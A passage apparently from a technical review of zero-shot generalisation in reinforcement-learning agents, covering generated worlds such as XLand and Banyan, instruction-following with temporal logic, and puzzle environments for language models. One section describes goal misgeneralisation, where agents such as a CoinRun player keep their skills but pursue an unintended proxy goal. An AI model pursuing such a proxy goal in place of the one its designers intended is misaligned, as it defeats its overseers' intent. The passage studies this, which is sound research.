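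The agent has to explore because nobody shows it which pair works. If it tries the pyramid first, the sphere is gone and the attempt fails. To benefit from a second attempt, it must remember what happened in the first. It may also have to plan a route that keeps the sphere away from the pyramid. Small error rates add up over a long task. An agent with a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step survives 100 steps only about 37% of the time.

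Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Context and Diversity Matter*, analyse how networks learn to predict an unfamiliar environment. They distinguish environment recognition, in which the network uses its input to pick the best match among environments it memorised in training, from environment learning, in which it works out the new environment from the input itself. This resembles the difference between the memorising and general estimators in the regression experiments. The error bound for recognition includes the mismatch between the new environment and its nearest training environment, which no amount of experience removes. For environment learning, the bound shrinks with experience:

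$$\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{\frac{2\,|O|\,|S|\,|A|\,\ln(4|O|/\delta)}{T}}$$

TV is the total variation distance between the predicted and true probabilities, T is the number of steps of experience in the input, and |O|, |S| and |A| are the numbers of possible observations, states and actions. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ, but only once T is large enough. For a grid with 36 cells and five moves, T must be about 1.2 million when δ = 0.05, so the formula is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for predicting an error. The bound also assumes that the experience covers every state and action evenly, and while researchers can give a predictor such data, an agent has to collect it.

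### How to build a generated world

DeepMind's XLand is a simulated 3D playground. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, generate each task by combining a world, a game and the behaviour of any other players. The world consists of terrain and a few objects, which are cubes, spheres, pyramids or slabs in black, purple or yellow. The game gives each player a goal made from simple relations, such as being near, on, seeing or holding something. One goal might be "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or see the opponent". The reward at each time step is

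$$r_g(s)=\max_i\min_j\phi_{ij}(s)$$

where φᵢⱼ is 1 if relation j of option i holds in state s, and 0 otherwise. The minimum is 1 only if every relation in an option holds, and the maximum is 1 if at least one option is satisfied. Goals of this form can express any Boolean combination of the relations, though not an order in time, which the temporal-logic instructions in the next section add.

XLand agents receive the goal as part of their input, and the physics never changes. In Alchemy, a benchmark from the same year, the agent has to discover how each potion changes the properties of stones, because the hidden chemistry changes between episodes. A version called Symbolic Alchemy replaces the 3D scenes with lists of features. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) report in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* that a memory-based agent with a small transformer did only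 marginally better than a random heuristic on the benchmark.

Bauer and colleagues took inspiration from Alchemy when they built XLand 2.0, which adds production rules. Each rule has a condition, such as "yellow sphere near black cube", and a list of objects to create. When the condition is met, the new objects replace the ones in the condition. The generator can hide a whole rule, one of its objects or the relation that triggers it, so the agent may have to experiment to discover what is hidden. The system allows more than 10⁴⁰ different tasks.

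XLand-MiniGrid (2024) uses the same kind of rules and goals in a small 2D grid, which takes much less compute to simulate. Kinetix (2025) generates 2D physics problems with shapes, joints, motors and thrusters. The goal is always to make a green object touch a blue one without touching a red one.

| World | What changes between tasks | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| XLand | Terrain, objects, goals, other players | Physics |
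| XLand 2.0 | The same, plus the production rules | Physics, the form of the rules |
| Alchemy | Which potion has which effect | The kinds of stones and potions |
| Kinetix | The arrangement of shapes and machinery | Physics, the goal |

### What the XLand agents learned to do

The two XLand studies remain important reference points for scale. Stooke and colleagues trained agents on 700,000 games and tested them on held-out tasks. The final agent earned some reward on 95% of the test tasks. The rest were impossible even for people, for example because they required making an uncooperative opponent hold an object.

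"Some reward" is a weak standard, since the agent only has to meet the goal for one time step out of 900. A better measure is its average reward of 585 on a separate set of handmade tasks. The maximum is 900, so this is at least 65% of the best possible result. These tasks included hide and seek and capture the flag, neither of which occurred in training. Hide and seek was a new combination of familiar goals, because the agent had already played games in which it had to see its opponent, but the opponent had a different goal.

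The agents were less convincing on tasks that required reasoning. In one handmade puzzle, the agent had to place a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one but not near each other. The solution is a line with the purple cube in the middle. The agent moved the cubes around for most of a minute until it happened to reach a correct arrangement, then left them alone. This is trial and error, though it is a useful fallback, particularly since the agent never observes its reward. In a version of rock-paper-scissors played with coloured spheres, the agent learned to steal its opponent's yellow sphere but did not look for the purple one that would have countered it.

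Bauer and colleagues trained the Adaptive Agent on a pool of 25 billion tasks in XLand 2.0. During training, the agent had one to six trials of 10 to 40 seconds at each task, and it kept its memory when the world reset between trials. They tested it on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator and on 30 handmade single-player tasks. Scores compare the agent's reward in the last trial with that of a copy fine-tuned on the test tasks, so a score of 1 means it matched that copy, which isn't necessarily perfect play.

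With more trials, the agent improved on over 80% of the generated test tasks. On the handmade tasks it improved about as fast as human players, although the players reported lag that may have lowered their scores. In one task, where combining the wrong pair of objects makes them disappear, the agent spent the first trial or two trying different pairs. It then repeated the successful combination more and more efficiently, and after eight trials it performed almost as well as the fine-tuned copy.

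The agent's failures match gaps in its training. It could not solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, though people could. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand. The agent also stopped improving after 13 trials when it had trained with at most six. With training on up to 24 trials and a longer memory, it kept improving over episodes lasting more than half an hour.

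In both studies, choosing suitable training tasks was essential. Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to learn from, so the training program kept selecting tasks at the edge of the agent's ability. Removing this selection from a later stage of the first study cut performance by about 65%, and the Adaptive Agent also did much worse when tasks were sampled uniformly. Because the selection depends on the agent's current ability, the training distribution shifts as the agent improves, and no fixed prior weight describes how much it practised a given task.

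Agents trained on 25 billion tasks also did better on new ones than agents trained on 200 million, and the larger network gained more from the larger pool. But the larger pool had both more worlds (50,000 instead of 4,000) and more games (500,000 instead of 50,000), so the comparison doesn't show which kind of diversity helped. Studies on this scale are still rare, as Grigsby and colleagues noted. Much of the recent progress has come from smaller worlds that researchers can control more closely.

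### Separating three kinds of diversity

Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, built a grid world called Banyan to vary three kinds of diversity separately. Each task combines:

- a layout, which fixes the walls and the starting positions of objects on a six-by-six grid;
- a tree shape, or topology, which determines which steps produce the goal object and in what order;
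- an object assignment, which determines the objects used in those steps.

One tree shape might be "combine two objects, then combine the result with a third". The same plan works when the objects change, but a different shape requires a new plan. Trees range from depth one, where the agent only has to pick up the goal object, to depth six. The agent sees the grid and the goal but not the recipe. If it combines the wrong pair and uses up an object it needs, the episode ends with a penalty.

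Seth and colleagues trained agents on a first set of tasks and then switched to a second set without stopping the training. They varied the size of the first set along one axis at a time, from 1 to 10,000 layouts or object assignments, or from 1 to 256 tree shapes. The second set always contained 10,000 unseen layouts or object assignments, or 256 unseen tree shapes. Every agent got 100 million steps on each set, however diverse it was. The main measure is the transfer gap:

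$$\Delta_i=S_{\text{start}}(d_i)-S_{\text{end}}(d_{i-1})$$

S_end(dᵢ₋₁) is the success rate at the end of training on one set of tasks, and S_start(dᵢ) is the success rate at the start of the next. An agent that finishes the first set at 0.80 and starts the second at 0.30 has a gap of −0.50. The weights are not frozen in this experiment, but at the start of a new set, training has barely adapted them to it, so S_start(dᵢ) is close to the result of a frozen-weights test. The agent's memory clears after each episode, so it can't carry experience over from earlier attempts.

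The transfer gap shrank towards zero as diversity increased along any of the three axes, with two quite different learning algorithms. A small transfer gap, like a small generalisation gap, means little if success is low, but here success was also high. In a longer experiment with 256 layouts and 256 tree shapes in each set, agents began each new set at about the level they had reached on the previous one, around 0.8.

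The result on tree shapes is encouraging after the failures on chains of grammar rules, since a new shape requires familiar kinds of step in an unfamiliar order. Banyan agents have the advantage of seeing each intermediate object they make. But the success rates are averages over all six depths. An agent that solved every task up to depth five and none at depth six would average 0.83, so the averages don't show whether agents can handle the longest chains.

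The rules for combining objects also stay fixed, so two objects that make a purple cube in training also make one in the test. Seth and colleagues prevented particular combinations from recurring between sets in the longer experiment, but no test contradicts a rule the agent has learned. Banyan therefore measures whether agents can apply fixed rules in new places and orders, and provides little evidence about whether they could discover that the rules had changed.

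The improvement was smaller in a second world, where the agent pushes a point around a continuous arena to collect and combine objects. Increasing the number of object assignments from 1 to 1,000 reduced the gap from about −0.95 to about −0.5, which still leaves a large drop in performance.

### When training continues

Adding diversity helped less when agents had to keep learning. Seth and colleagues trained agents on ten sets of tasks in turn, each with new layouts and tree shapes.

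| Layouts and tree shapes in each set | Combinations of the two | Success at the end of the tenth set |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of each | 256 | 0.94 |
| 32 of each | 1,024 | 0.89 |
| 64 of each | 4,096 | 0.87 |
| 128 of each | 16,384 | 0.83 |
| 256 of each | 65,536 | 0.81 |

With 16 layouts and shapes, end-of-set success rose from 0.69 on the first set to 0.94 on the tenth, but with 256 it rose only from 0.77 to 0.81. The agents with the most varied training still kept improving on the first set, reaching 0.93 without practising it again. Seth and colleagues think these agents keep refining what all the sets have in common but stop learning what is specific to each new one.

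Part of the difference may come from memorisation. The success rates at the end of a set measure performance on tasks the agent has just practised, and the amount of training is the same at every level of diversity. Each combination gets about 390,000 steps of practice when there are 256 of them, but only about 1,500, or roughly six full-length episodes, when there are 65,536, so the agent has much less chance to memorise them. But memorisation can't easily explain why the agents trained with the most diversity did better on the first set than on the tenth, unless the first happened to be easier.

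The pattern held with larger networks, with a transformer in place of the recurrent memory, and with three methods designed to help networks keep learning. It also appeared in Kinetix. Diversity helped at the start of a new set, which is the moment that matters for an agent whose weights stay frozen after training. Developers who plan to keep training an agent may want less diversity, at least with current methods.

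### New rules and new families of task

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, distinguish two ways to make training more diverse. Task scaling adds new goals, constraints or starting positions under fixed rules. Environment scaling changes the rules themselves: which actions are available, what they do, what the agent observes or what feedback it gets. Two environments count as different only if an agent could tell them apart by interacting with them, so rewriting the hidden code is not enough. This is a position paper without a decisive experiment, but the distinction is useful. Banyan scales tasks, while XLand 2.0 also scales environments through its production rules, though these all share one format.

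Grigsby and colleagues tested both kinds of diversity in a small navigation world. Each task scrambled the labels of the cells in a grid and assigned a hidden reward to each cell, so an agent had to work out how it was moving and where to go. A standard meta-learning agent improved on unseen tasks when training included more scramblings or more reward patterns. It needed many of both to perform nearly as well on unseen tasks as it did in training.

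Training on one kind of diversity can have narrow benefits. Grigsby and colleagues trained agents to control a simulated walker with 10,000 variations of its body and surroundings, but rewarded them only for walking forward. With new bodies, the standard agent could walk and could also meet the closely related goals of standing and running. It failed when the reward was for walking backward or crouching, even though its input included the rewards it was earning.

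They developed a hybrid agent to address this weakness. Alongside ordinary meta-learning, it learns without rewards to pursue many possible objectives, each described by a list of numbers z. Its network also turns each state s into a list of features φ(s). On a new task, the agent estimates z from the rewards it collects, so that

$$r(s)\approx\phi(s)^{\top}z$$

and then acts on that objective. The weights stay fixed while z changes. The hybrid adapted to the walker's new goals and kept improving for longer than the two episodes per task it had experienced in training.

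The agent then failed a harder test, Meta-World, a collection of 50 task families for a robot arm at a table, such as pressing buttons and opening doors. Grigsby and colleagues trained on 45 of the families, with 100 goal variations in each, and held out the other five. The agent matched standard meta-learning on the training families but almost never succeeded on the held-out ones, whether it followed rewards directly or estimated z.

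The result comes from a single training run, and robot control differs from symbolic puzzles. It is still valuable because few studies of agents hold out entire task families. The 4,500 training tasks came from only 45 families, and the agent did not learn the missing skills from variation within a family.

Grigsby and colleagues also gave the agent a simpler new goal in all 50 environments, which was to move the gripper to a hidden target. They chose targets near positions the agent had already visited while exploring. When the agent estimated z from rewards, it kept improving over many episodes. This suggests that the agent can identify a new objective if it has already learned the behaviour needed to achieve it, and that the held-out skills required behaviour it had never learned.

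### Building symmetry into the learner

New action and observation spaces pose a more basic problem, because a standard network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs and learns separate weights for each. *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Kirsch, Flennerhag and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two slot machines. If the first machine usually pays better in training, a standard recurrent learner may learn to choose it regardless of the rewards, even when the second is better.

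Their alternative starts with a simple network that connects every input to every action. They replace the number on each connection with a tiny recurrent network that has its own memory but shares its weights with all the others. These networks receive the reward and exchange messages based on the observation and the previous action. As the agent gains experience, their memories change while the shared weights stay frozen. Since every connection follows the same learning rule, the agent has no built-in way to favour the first input or action. Researchers can also add connections for new inputs or actions without adding weights.

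In the terms of the Bayesian theory, the design forces a task and its relabelled copies to have the same prior weight, even if the generator produced only one of them. The benefits show up in several tests:

- A learner trained on eight slot machines lost about 17 units of reward over 100 pulls when it faced twelve, compared with always choosing the best machine. A learner trained on twelve lost the same amount.
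- In three classic control problems, including balancing a pole on a cart, shuffling the observations and actions did not hurt the symmetric learner. The standard one failed.
- In a grid world where hearts gave +1 and traps −1, Kirsch and colleagues swapped the rewards. The standard learner went on collecting hearts and lost points, while the symmetric one learned to collect traps.
- After training only on a grid world, the symmetric learner improved at balancing the pole, and the standard one did not.

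The last result is the most ambitious, but it needed help. Kirsch and colleagues randomly mixed the grid-world observations during training, because the learner would otherwise have seen only 0s and 1s. They also made learning easier by rewarding every move towards the target.

The symmetric learner's flexibility comes with less knowledge at the start of each task. In the original heart-and-trap world, it earned almost no reward at first, while the standard learner collected hearts immediately. It can also run about 256 times slower if it has as many tiny networks as the standard learner has weights. Symmetry handles relabelled or additional inputs, but it does not provide a new skill or a longer plan.

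Learned update rules also transfer across very different environments, but the policy's weights do not stay frozen. Kirsch and colleagues describe methods that meta-learn an objective function, the quantity that a network is trained to improve. On a new task, an ordinary network trains on that objective by backpropagation, so the policy still has to learn the task through weight updates. These methods have the same symmetries as the tiny networks, because backpropagation applies one rule to every weight. Their successes are evidence that learning algorithms can transfer, but they do not count as zero-shot transfer here.

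### Skill with the wrong goal

The learner that kept collecting hearts could still find its way around the grid and reach an object, but it pursued the wrong one. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent's abilities carry over to a new situation but it pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

The best-known demonstration of an agent learning the wrong goal is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). The agent played CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels in which it runs and jumps past obstacles to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and reached the right-hand end, but it often ran straight past the coin.

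During training, the goals "get the coin" and "go to the far right" lead to the same behaviour, so the reward can't favour one over the other. Testing on thousands of new levels would not reveal which goal the agent had learned if the coin stayed on the right in all of them, and the generalisation gap could be close to zero. If the coin moved, the gap would grow, but it would not show whether the agent had become less skilled or was heading for the wrong place.

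A high score on new tasks is therefore weak evidence about an agent's goal unless the tests separate that goal from whatever accompanied it in training. In CoinRun, this means moving the coin and recording both whether the agent reaches the end and whether it collects the coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in even a small percentage of the training levels made the failure much less common. XLand's generator does something similar on a large scale by giving the agent many different goals in the same kinds of world. But a generator can only break the associations it varies, and in a large world its designers may not know which ones remain.

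## Agents given the task as a formal instruction

Researchers can reduce ambiguity about the goal by stating every task in an exact language and varying the instructions widely in training. At test time, the agent gets a formula for a new task, with no solved examples or practice attempts, and its weights stay frozen. Its transfer is therefore zero-shot in both senses of the term. Such agents can carry out many instructions longer than any they practised. Much of this success comes from software that breaks the instruction into familiar steps, and the agents still fail when they misread an event, choose a short-sighted route or pursue something impossible.

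### From an instruction to an automaton

Most of this work uses linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 to specify how a system should behave over time. Its symbols stand for events that are true or false at each moment, such as "the agent is at a". F a means that a happens eventually, G a that a always holds, and a U b that a holds until b happens. With ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and", the instruction "reach a, then b, and avoid c until then" becomes

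$$\neg c\ \mathsf{U}\ \big(a\wedge(\neg c\ \mathsf{U}\ b)\big)$$

Software can turn this formula into an automaton, a machine with a few states that tracks progress. If at most one symbol is true at a time, it works like this:

| State | Remaining instruction | At a | At b | At c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬c U (a ∧ (¬c U b)) | Go to state 2 | Stay | Fail |
| 2 | ¬c U b | Stay | Succeed | Fail |

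An agent that visits b first gets no credit for it, because the automaton is still in state 1.

Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021), in *LTL2Action*, obtain the remaining instruction directly, by rewriting the formula after every step. Their rule for "until" is

$$\mathrm{prog}(\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi)=\mathrm{prog}(\psi)\vee\big(\mathrm{prog}(\varphi)\wedge(\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi)\big)$$

where ∨ means "or" and prog gives what is left of a formula after the current step. On an empty cell, ¬c is true and a is false, so the example formula stays as it was. At a, it simplifies to ¬c U b. At c, both sides of the "or" are false, and the instruction has failed.

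The policy receives the current observation together with the remaining instruction. It earns +1 when the instruction reduces to "true" and −1 when it reduces to "false". Vaezipoor and colleagues prove that the best policy of this kind earns as much as the best policy with access to the whole history. The network therefore needs no memory of its progress, whereas the grammar networks had to store intermediate results internally. The scheme still needs a labelling function, which identifies the symbols that are true at each moment, and in most experiments the researchers supply a perfect one.

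### From new objects to new formulas

*Systematic Generalisation of Temporal Tasks through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (León, Shanahan and Belardinelli, 2020) uses a simpler temporal language with sequences, choices and a form of negation ("get something different from mud"). A symbolic module splits each instruction into single tasks and passes them to a neural network one at a time. León and colleagues trained the network on single tasks involving 6 or 20 objects, then tested it on other objects. In their Minecraft-like grid, the instruction contains a picture of the object, so a network can in principle handle a new object by matching pictures.

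Another experiment tested whether the agents used the instructions at all. Each test map held one object with a reward and one with a penalty, and the instruction pointed to either the rewarded object (reliable) or the penalised one (deceptive). An agent that follows instructions should score well in the reliable case and badly in the deceptive one. With six training objects, a standard vision network scored 3.89 with reliable instructions and 3.92 with deceptive ones, on a scale where a random agent scores 1, so the instruction made almost no difference. A network whose first layers matched the grid's tiles scored 3.25 with reliable instructions and 0.26 with deceptive ones, although its results varied widely between runs. On ordinary maps with new objects, the standard network had earned more reward, 2.87 against 1.80, so ranking the agents by reward would have favoured the one that ignored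 its instructions.

LTL2Action, by contrast, keeps the symbols the same and changes the formulas. Vaezipoor and colleagues trained agents on a seven-by-seven grid with 12 letters, each in two places. They drew the instructions from two sets, one of more than 970 million tasks with letters to avoid and one of over 5 × 10³⁹ tasks with several sequences to complete in parallel. For the parallel tasks, they raised the maximum depth from 5 in training to 15 in testing, and the number of sequences from 4 to 12. Average reward stayed at 0.97 or above out of a possible 1. On the avoidance tasks, doubling the depth from three to six did not hurt performance, but going from two parallel parts to three cut the average reward from 0.98 to 0.57. Since a violation scores −1 and running out of time scores 0, an average reward of 0.57 implies a success rate between 57% and about 79%.

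In *DeepLTL*, Jackermeier and Abate (2024) train the policy on random sequences of things to reach and avoid, starting with short ones, rather than on formulas. For the example instruction, the sequence is "reach a while avoiding c, then reach b while avoiding c". Given a new formula, software builds its automaton and lists the paths to success, and the agent follows the path with the highest predicted reward. The method also handles endless tasks, such as visiting a and b over and over. On complex finite formulas, DeepLTL succeeded in 97–100% of attempts on the letter grid and 90–98% in a world where a simulated robot moves between coloured zones. On the same formulas, LTL2Action succeeded in 41–79% of attempts on the grid and 14–93% in the zone world.

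*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) gives the policy even less. Its method, GenZ-LTL, provides only the current step, such as "reach a while avoiding c", and moves to the next when the automaton changes state. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) compares five methods on formulas from the training distribution and on new ones with longer sequences or unfamiliar structure. On the letter grid, success was lower on the new formulas, falling from 98% to 94% for GenZ-LTL, from 83% to 70% for DeepLTL and from 59% to 1% for LTL2Action. Results were similar in the coloured zones.

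The deeper formulas on which LTL2Action did well were larger versions of the training templates, while the *SpecRLBench* formulas mix structures. This difference may explain why its performance dropped so sharply on *SpecRLBench*. Its starting performance was also much lower in this comparison, so it had probably not learned even the familiar formulas well.

*SpecRLBench* also reports that the success rates of LTL2Action and DeepLTL tended to fall as more alternatives were added to a goal, such as when "reach a" became "reach a or b or d". Adding alternatives makes the task easier, because more places count as success. The drop seems to come from the way the networks represent formulas. The extra symbols made the formula less familiar, which lowered success more than the easier task raised it.

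Newer methods try to represent formulas better. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate, 2025) addresses worlds where several symbols can be true at once, which earlier methods handle poorly. Its method describes each step by a logical formula, such as "a and not c", and was tested in a chess-based world. A February 2026 paper with the same title, by Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, presents a version called StructLTL, which adds an attention mechanism that lets the policy take future subgoals into account. SemLTL, from *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026), labels each automaton state with its meaning and builds states only as the agent needs them, which avoids constructing a huge automaton in advance.

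### How much the symbolic machinery contributes

Vaezipoor and colleagues' comparison separates the two contributions fairly well. The table gives average reward on the avoidance tasks. The GRU, a recurrent network, reads the formula as a string of symbols, and the graph network reads it as a tree.

| Network | Software rewrites the instruction | Trained size | Greater depth | More parallel parts |
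|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | No | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.35 |
| GRU | Yes | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Graph network | Yes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.57 |

Rewriting made the larger difference on instructions of the size used in training. It was not enough on deeper instructions, where the graph network earned more than twice as much reward as the GRU with the same software. Neither network performed well when instructions had an extra parallel part. The symbolic software tracks what remains to be done, but the network still has to interpret the formula it receives.

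GenZ-LTL leaves the network little of that work, because the network sees one subgoal at a time, each of a kind it has practised. A 50-step formula may be new to the system as a whole, but for the network it is closer to a new instance of a known task than to a new combination. The strong results are useful in practice, but they provide little evidence about whether networks can combine rules.

GenZ-LTL also simplifies the network's input. In the coloured-zone world, the agent normally has a separate set of distance readings for each colour. GenZ-LTL replaces these with two sets, one for the zone to reach and one for the nearest zones to avoid. "Reach blue, avoid green" and "reach yellow, avoid red" then produce the same input if the zones are arranged alike. The symmetric learner of Kirsch and colleagues also treated relabelled tasks alike, but its symmetry came from the network, whereas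 GenZ-LTL's comes from input that researchers designed by hand.

This preprocessing matters a great deal. In *Jaxolotl*, Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate (2026) reimplemented six methods in a common framework and trained each ten times. The "robot arm" column below shows success at guiding a simulated arm to some coloured regions and away from others. The last column shows results from a test that requires planning ahead.

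| Method | What the policy receives about the task | Robot arm | Planning ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | The remaining formula | 4% | 44.2% |
| GCRL-LTL (2023) | The next symbol to reach | 55% | 66.9% |
| DeepLTL | A sequence of steps | 51% | 83.6% |
| GenZ-LTL | The current step | 100% | 70.0% |
| SemLTL | The meaning of the automaton state | 51% | 67.5% |
| StructLTL | A sequence of logical formulas | 94% | 92.7% |

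Without the simplified observations, GenZ-LTL's success with the arm fell from 100% to 45%, though the lower figure varied considerably between training runs. The simplification requires observations that can be split by symbol. In a warehouse world where this wasn't possible, StructLTL did best, with 96%. The developers of DeepLTL and StructLTL contributed to *Jaxolotl*, so its finding that a rival method is nearly perfect on some tasks is more credible.

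The vocabulary in these experiments is small. *Jaxolotl* reports another experiment with the arm that added symbols in training but left the test tasks unchanged, and every method without simplified observations got worse. GCRL-LTL and the unsimplified GenZ-LTL had lost most of their success by 11 symbols, and StructLTL declined sharply beyond nine. The network has to learn which part of its observations belongs to each symbol, and the exact logic of the instruction does not help with that.

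### Short-sighted choices

An agent that follows an instruction one step at a time can reach a dead end. Vaezipoor and colleagues illustrate this with two rooms whose doors lock once the agent enters. Both rooms contain a blue square, but one also has a red square and the other a green one. If the instruction is "blue, then green", an agent that considers only the first step has no reason to prefer either room. That agent succeeded half the time, while their agent, which considers the whole remaining instruction, consistently chose the right room.

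Jackermeier and colleagues lengthened the delay between the choice and its consequences. Their agent steps onto one of two conveyor belts that it can't leave. Both belts pass the same intermediate goals, but only one leads to the final goal, and the task determines which. With more than one goal in the sequence, the success rates of GenZ-LTL and GCRL-LTL fell to 50%. Methods that receive the full task generally kept high success rates with sequences of up to 32 goals.

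The "planning ahead" column above comes from a harder version with coloured zones. Entering a purple zone removes all green zones for the rest of the attempt, so an agent that will need green later must avoid purple now, even though this rule isn't in the instruction. GenZ-LTL succeeds in only 70% of these attempts. SemLTL does no better, although its policy receives information about the full task. A network that receives the whole instruction can use it to plan, but it must still learn from training how early steps affect later ones.

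### Impossible and unsafe instructions

An automaton encodes the logic of an instruction but not the layout of the environment. If a formula contradicts itself, such as "eventually reach a and never reach a", no path through the automaton leads to success, so software can reject it in advance. But "reach a or b" is logically fine even if a wall surrounds every a, and an agent that picks a may keep trying until its time runs out.

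Guo and colleagues give each GenZ-LTL subgoal a time limit, after which the agent switches to an alternative. They argue that earlier methods could not recognise when a subgoal could not be reached. The limit helps only when the automaton has another path, and the agent can't tell from a timeout whether the subgoal is impossible or just slow to reach.

A single step forbidden by the "avoid" part of an instruction can make the instruction impossible to satisfy. Most methods only penalise violations and rely on the policy to learn to balance them against progress, whereas GenZ-LTL treats avoidance as a hard constraint during training. On endless letter-grid tasks that required repeated visits to several places, *SpecRLBench* recorded violations in 56% of attempts by GCRL-LTL, 37% by DeepLTL and 3% by GenZ-LTL. A policy that usually succeeds at short tasks may therefore be unsafe over long ones.

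### Learning what the symbols refer to

All these agents depend on the labelling function to connect symbols to raw observations, which is known as symbol grounding. If the function mislabels another object as a, the automaton moves to state 2 and the agent heads for b too early, even though it is correctly following the instruction for that state.

Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, train a grounder, a network that recognises symbols in images, alongside the policy. Nobody labels the images. The grounder learns from the instructions and the final rewards, with the help of an automaton that accepts probabilities:

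$$\tilde q_t=\sum_j \tilde p_t[j]\,\big(\tilde q_{t-1}T_j\big)$$

Here p̃ₜ[j] is the grounder's probability that symbol j is true at step t, q̃ₜ lists the probabilities of the automaton's states, and Tⱼ describes the state changes that symbol j causes. Suppose the automaton in the example is in state 1, and the grounder gives a 70% probability that an image shows a and a 30% probability that it shows c. The automaton then has a 70% chance of being in state 2 and a 30% chance of having failed. If the agent then reaches b and earns +1, the image can't have shown c, because c would have ended the attempt with −1. Training therefore raises the probability that the grounder gives a for that image.

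A single task may not determine what the symbols mean, since several wrong mappings can predict the same rewards. Pannacci and colleagues trained on 10,000 formulas, which use the symbols in different roles and so rule out many of these mappings. In a Minecraft-like grid, the grounder became reliable within about the first 5% of the training run. On the parallel-sequence tasks with longer sequences than in training, the agent earned an average reward of 0.999, the same as an agent with a perfect labelling function. A 2020 method by Kuo, Katz and Barbu, which also learns without labels but builds a separate network for each formula, earned 0.430.

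Avoidance tasks were harder. On longer ones in the same grid, the reward fell to 0.767 with the learned grounder and 0.745 with perfect labels. In a second world with continuous movement, every method, including the one with perfect labels, failed even on avoidance tasks of the trained size. The learned grounder was more than 95% accurate there, so the difficulty was in learning the policy. The experiments assume that exactly one symbol is true at a time and that every symbol refers to the agent's location, so grounding may be much harder in richer worlds.

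### Transforming a known task

A new task can also be specified by its relation to an old one. Lampinen and McClelland (2020), in *Transforming task representations to perform novel tasks*, trained networks to represent each task as a list of numbers. They then trained a meta-mapping, which transforms one task's representation into another's. From pairs such as "win at this card game" and "lose at this card game", the system can learn what changes between winning and losing, and apply the same change to a game it has only tried to win.

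Lampinen and McClelland often reported 80 to 90% performance on novel tasks without any data from them, even when the new task contradicted earlier experience. The approach worked for regression, image classification and reinforcement learning. It requires no formal language or automaton, but a learned transformation is reliable only as far as it generalises from the training pairs, while rewriting an LTL formula always preserves its meaning. The method is a borderline case of frozen weights, because a second network uses each task's representation to generate the weights that perform it.

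Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, change the task by replacing its reward function. A world model is a network that predicts how an environment will respond to actions, and it usually learns to predict rewards as well, which ties it to its training task. Tamassia and colleagues make the reward depend only on a few symbolic properties, such as the agent's coordinates. In a grid world with a goal at (x_g, y_g), the predicted chance of a reward is

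$$\Pr(x=x_g)\cdot\Pr(y=y_g)$$

If the model assigns a probability of 90% to each of the goal's two coordinates, the probability of both is 81%. A user can set a new goal by changing the coordinates, and a search algorithm can plan with the model without further training. Tamassia and colleagues also let the agent practise the new task using the model's predictions, but this changes the weights.

The model needs only one training task, whereas LTL agents practise on a variety of instructions, but the new task must use the same symbols and laws of motion. The grounding problem is acute with a single training goal, because a model can predict every reward correctly while confusing the coordinates of all the other cells. Planning for a new goal may then lead the agent to the wrong place. Tamassia and colleagues therefore recommend giving the model the true symbols for at least some of the states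 it visits.

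## Language models trained on generated puzzles

A language model's pretraining data probably includes text about sorting, Sudoku and graph algorithms. Agents that follow temporal-logic formulas, by contrast, start training with random weights, so their skills come from their training tasks and the software around them. Training a language model on many kinds of puzzle improves its performance on kinds that were left out, but much of the gain seems to come from better use of skills it already had. Training on a single kind of puzzle often fails to transfer. In the tests below, except where noted, the weights stay frozen and the prompt states the puzzle's rules without solved examples.

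### How a verifiable environment works

A verifiable environment is a program that generates problems and checks the answers. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) builds each one from a prompt template, a problem generator and an automatic checker. A difficulty setting d controls how hard the generated problems are.

In their sorting environment, the list has roughly 3 × 1.1^d numbers, which is three at d = 0, eight at d = 10 and twenty at d = 20. The checker sorts the list itself and gives the reward

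$$R=\left(\frac{x}{N}\right)^{10}$$

where x is the number of positions the model got right out of N. A model that swaps two numbers in a list of ten gets eight positions right and earns only 0.11. A list of the wrong length earns −0.5, and an answer that the checker can't read as a list earns −1.

The Sudoku environment creates puzzles and checks answers without solving any puzzles itself. Its generator starts from a finished grid, swaps rows and columns, relabels the digits and blanks out some cells. Its checker only tests whether each row, column and box contains every digit once, so it accepts any valid solution. Many problems are much easier to check than to solve, so a simple program can set puzzles that are hard for the model.

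Each such environment is a task family, and difficulty is one of the settings that vary within it. The word "environment" can be misleading here. Under Zhang and colleagues' definitions, adding puzzle generators would probably count as task scaling, because the model always interacts in the same way, by reading a prompt and writing an answer.

### Why the starting model matters

During training, the model makes several attempts at each problem (16 in RLVE), and the checker scores them. The algorithm then makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. This resembles the outer loop of meta-training, but the model is usually told the rule instead of inferring it from support examples, and it can write out its reasoning before it answers.

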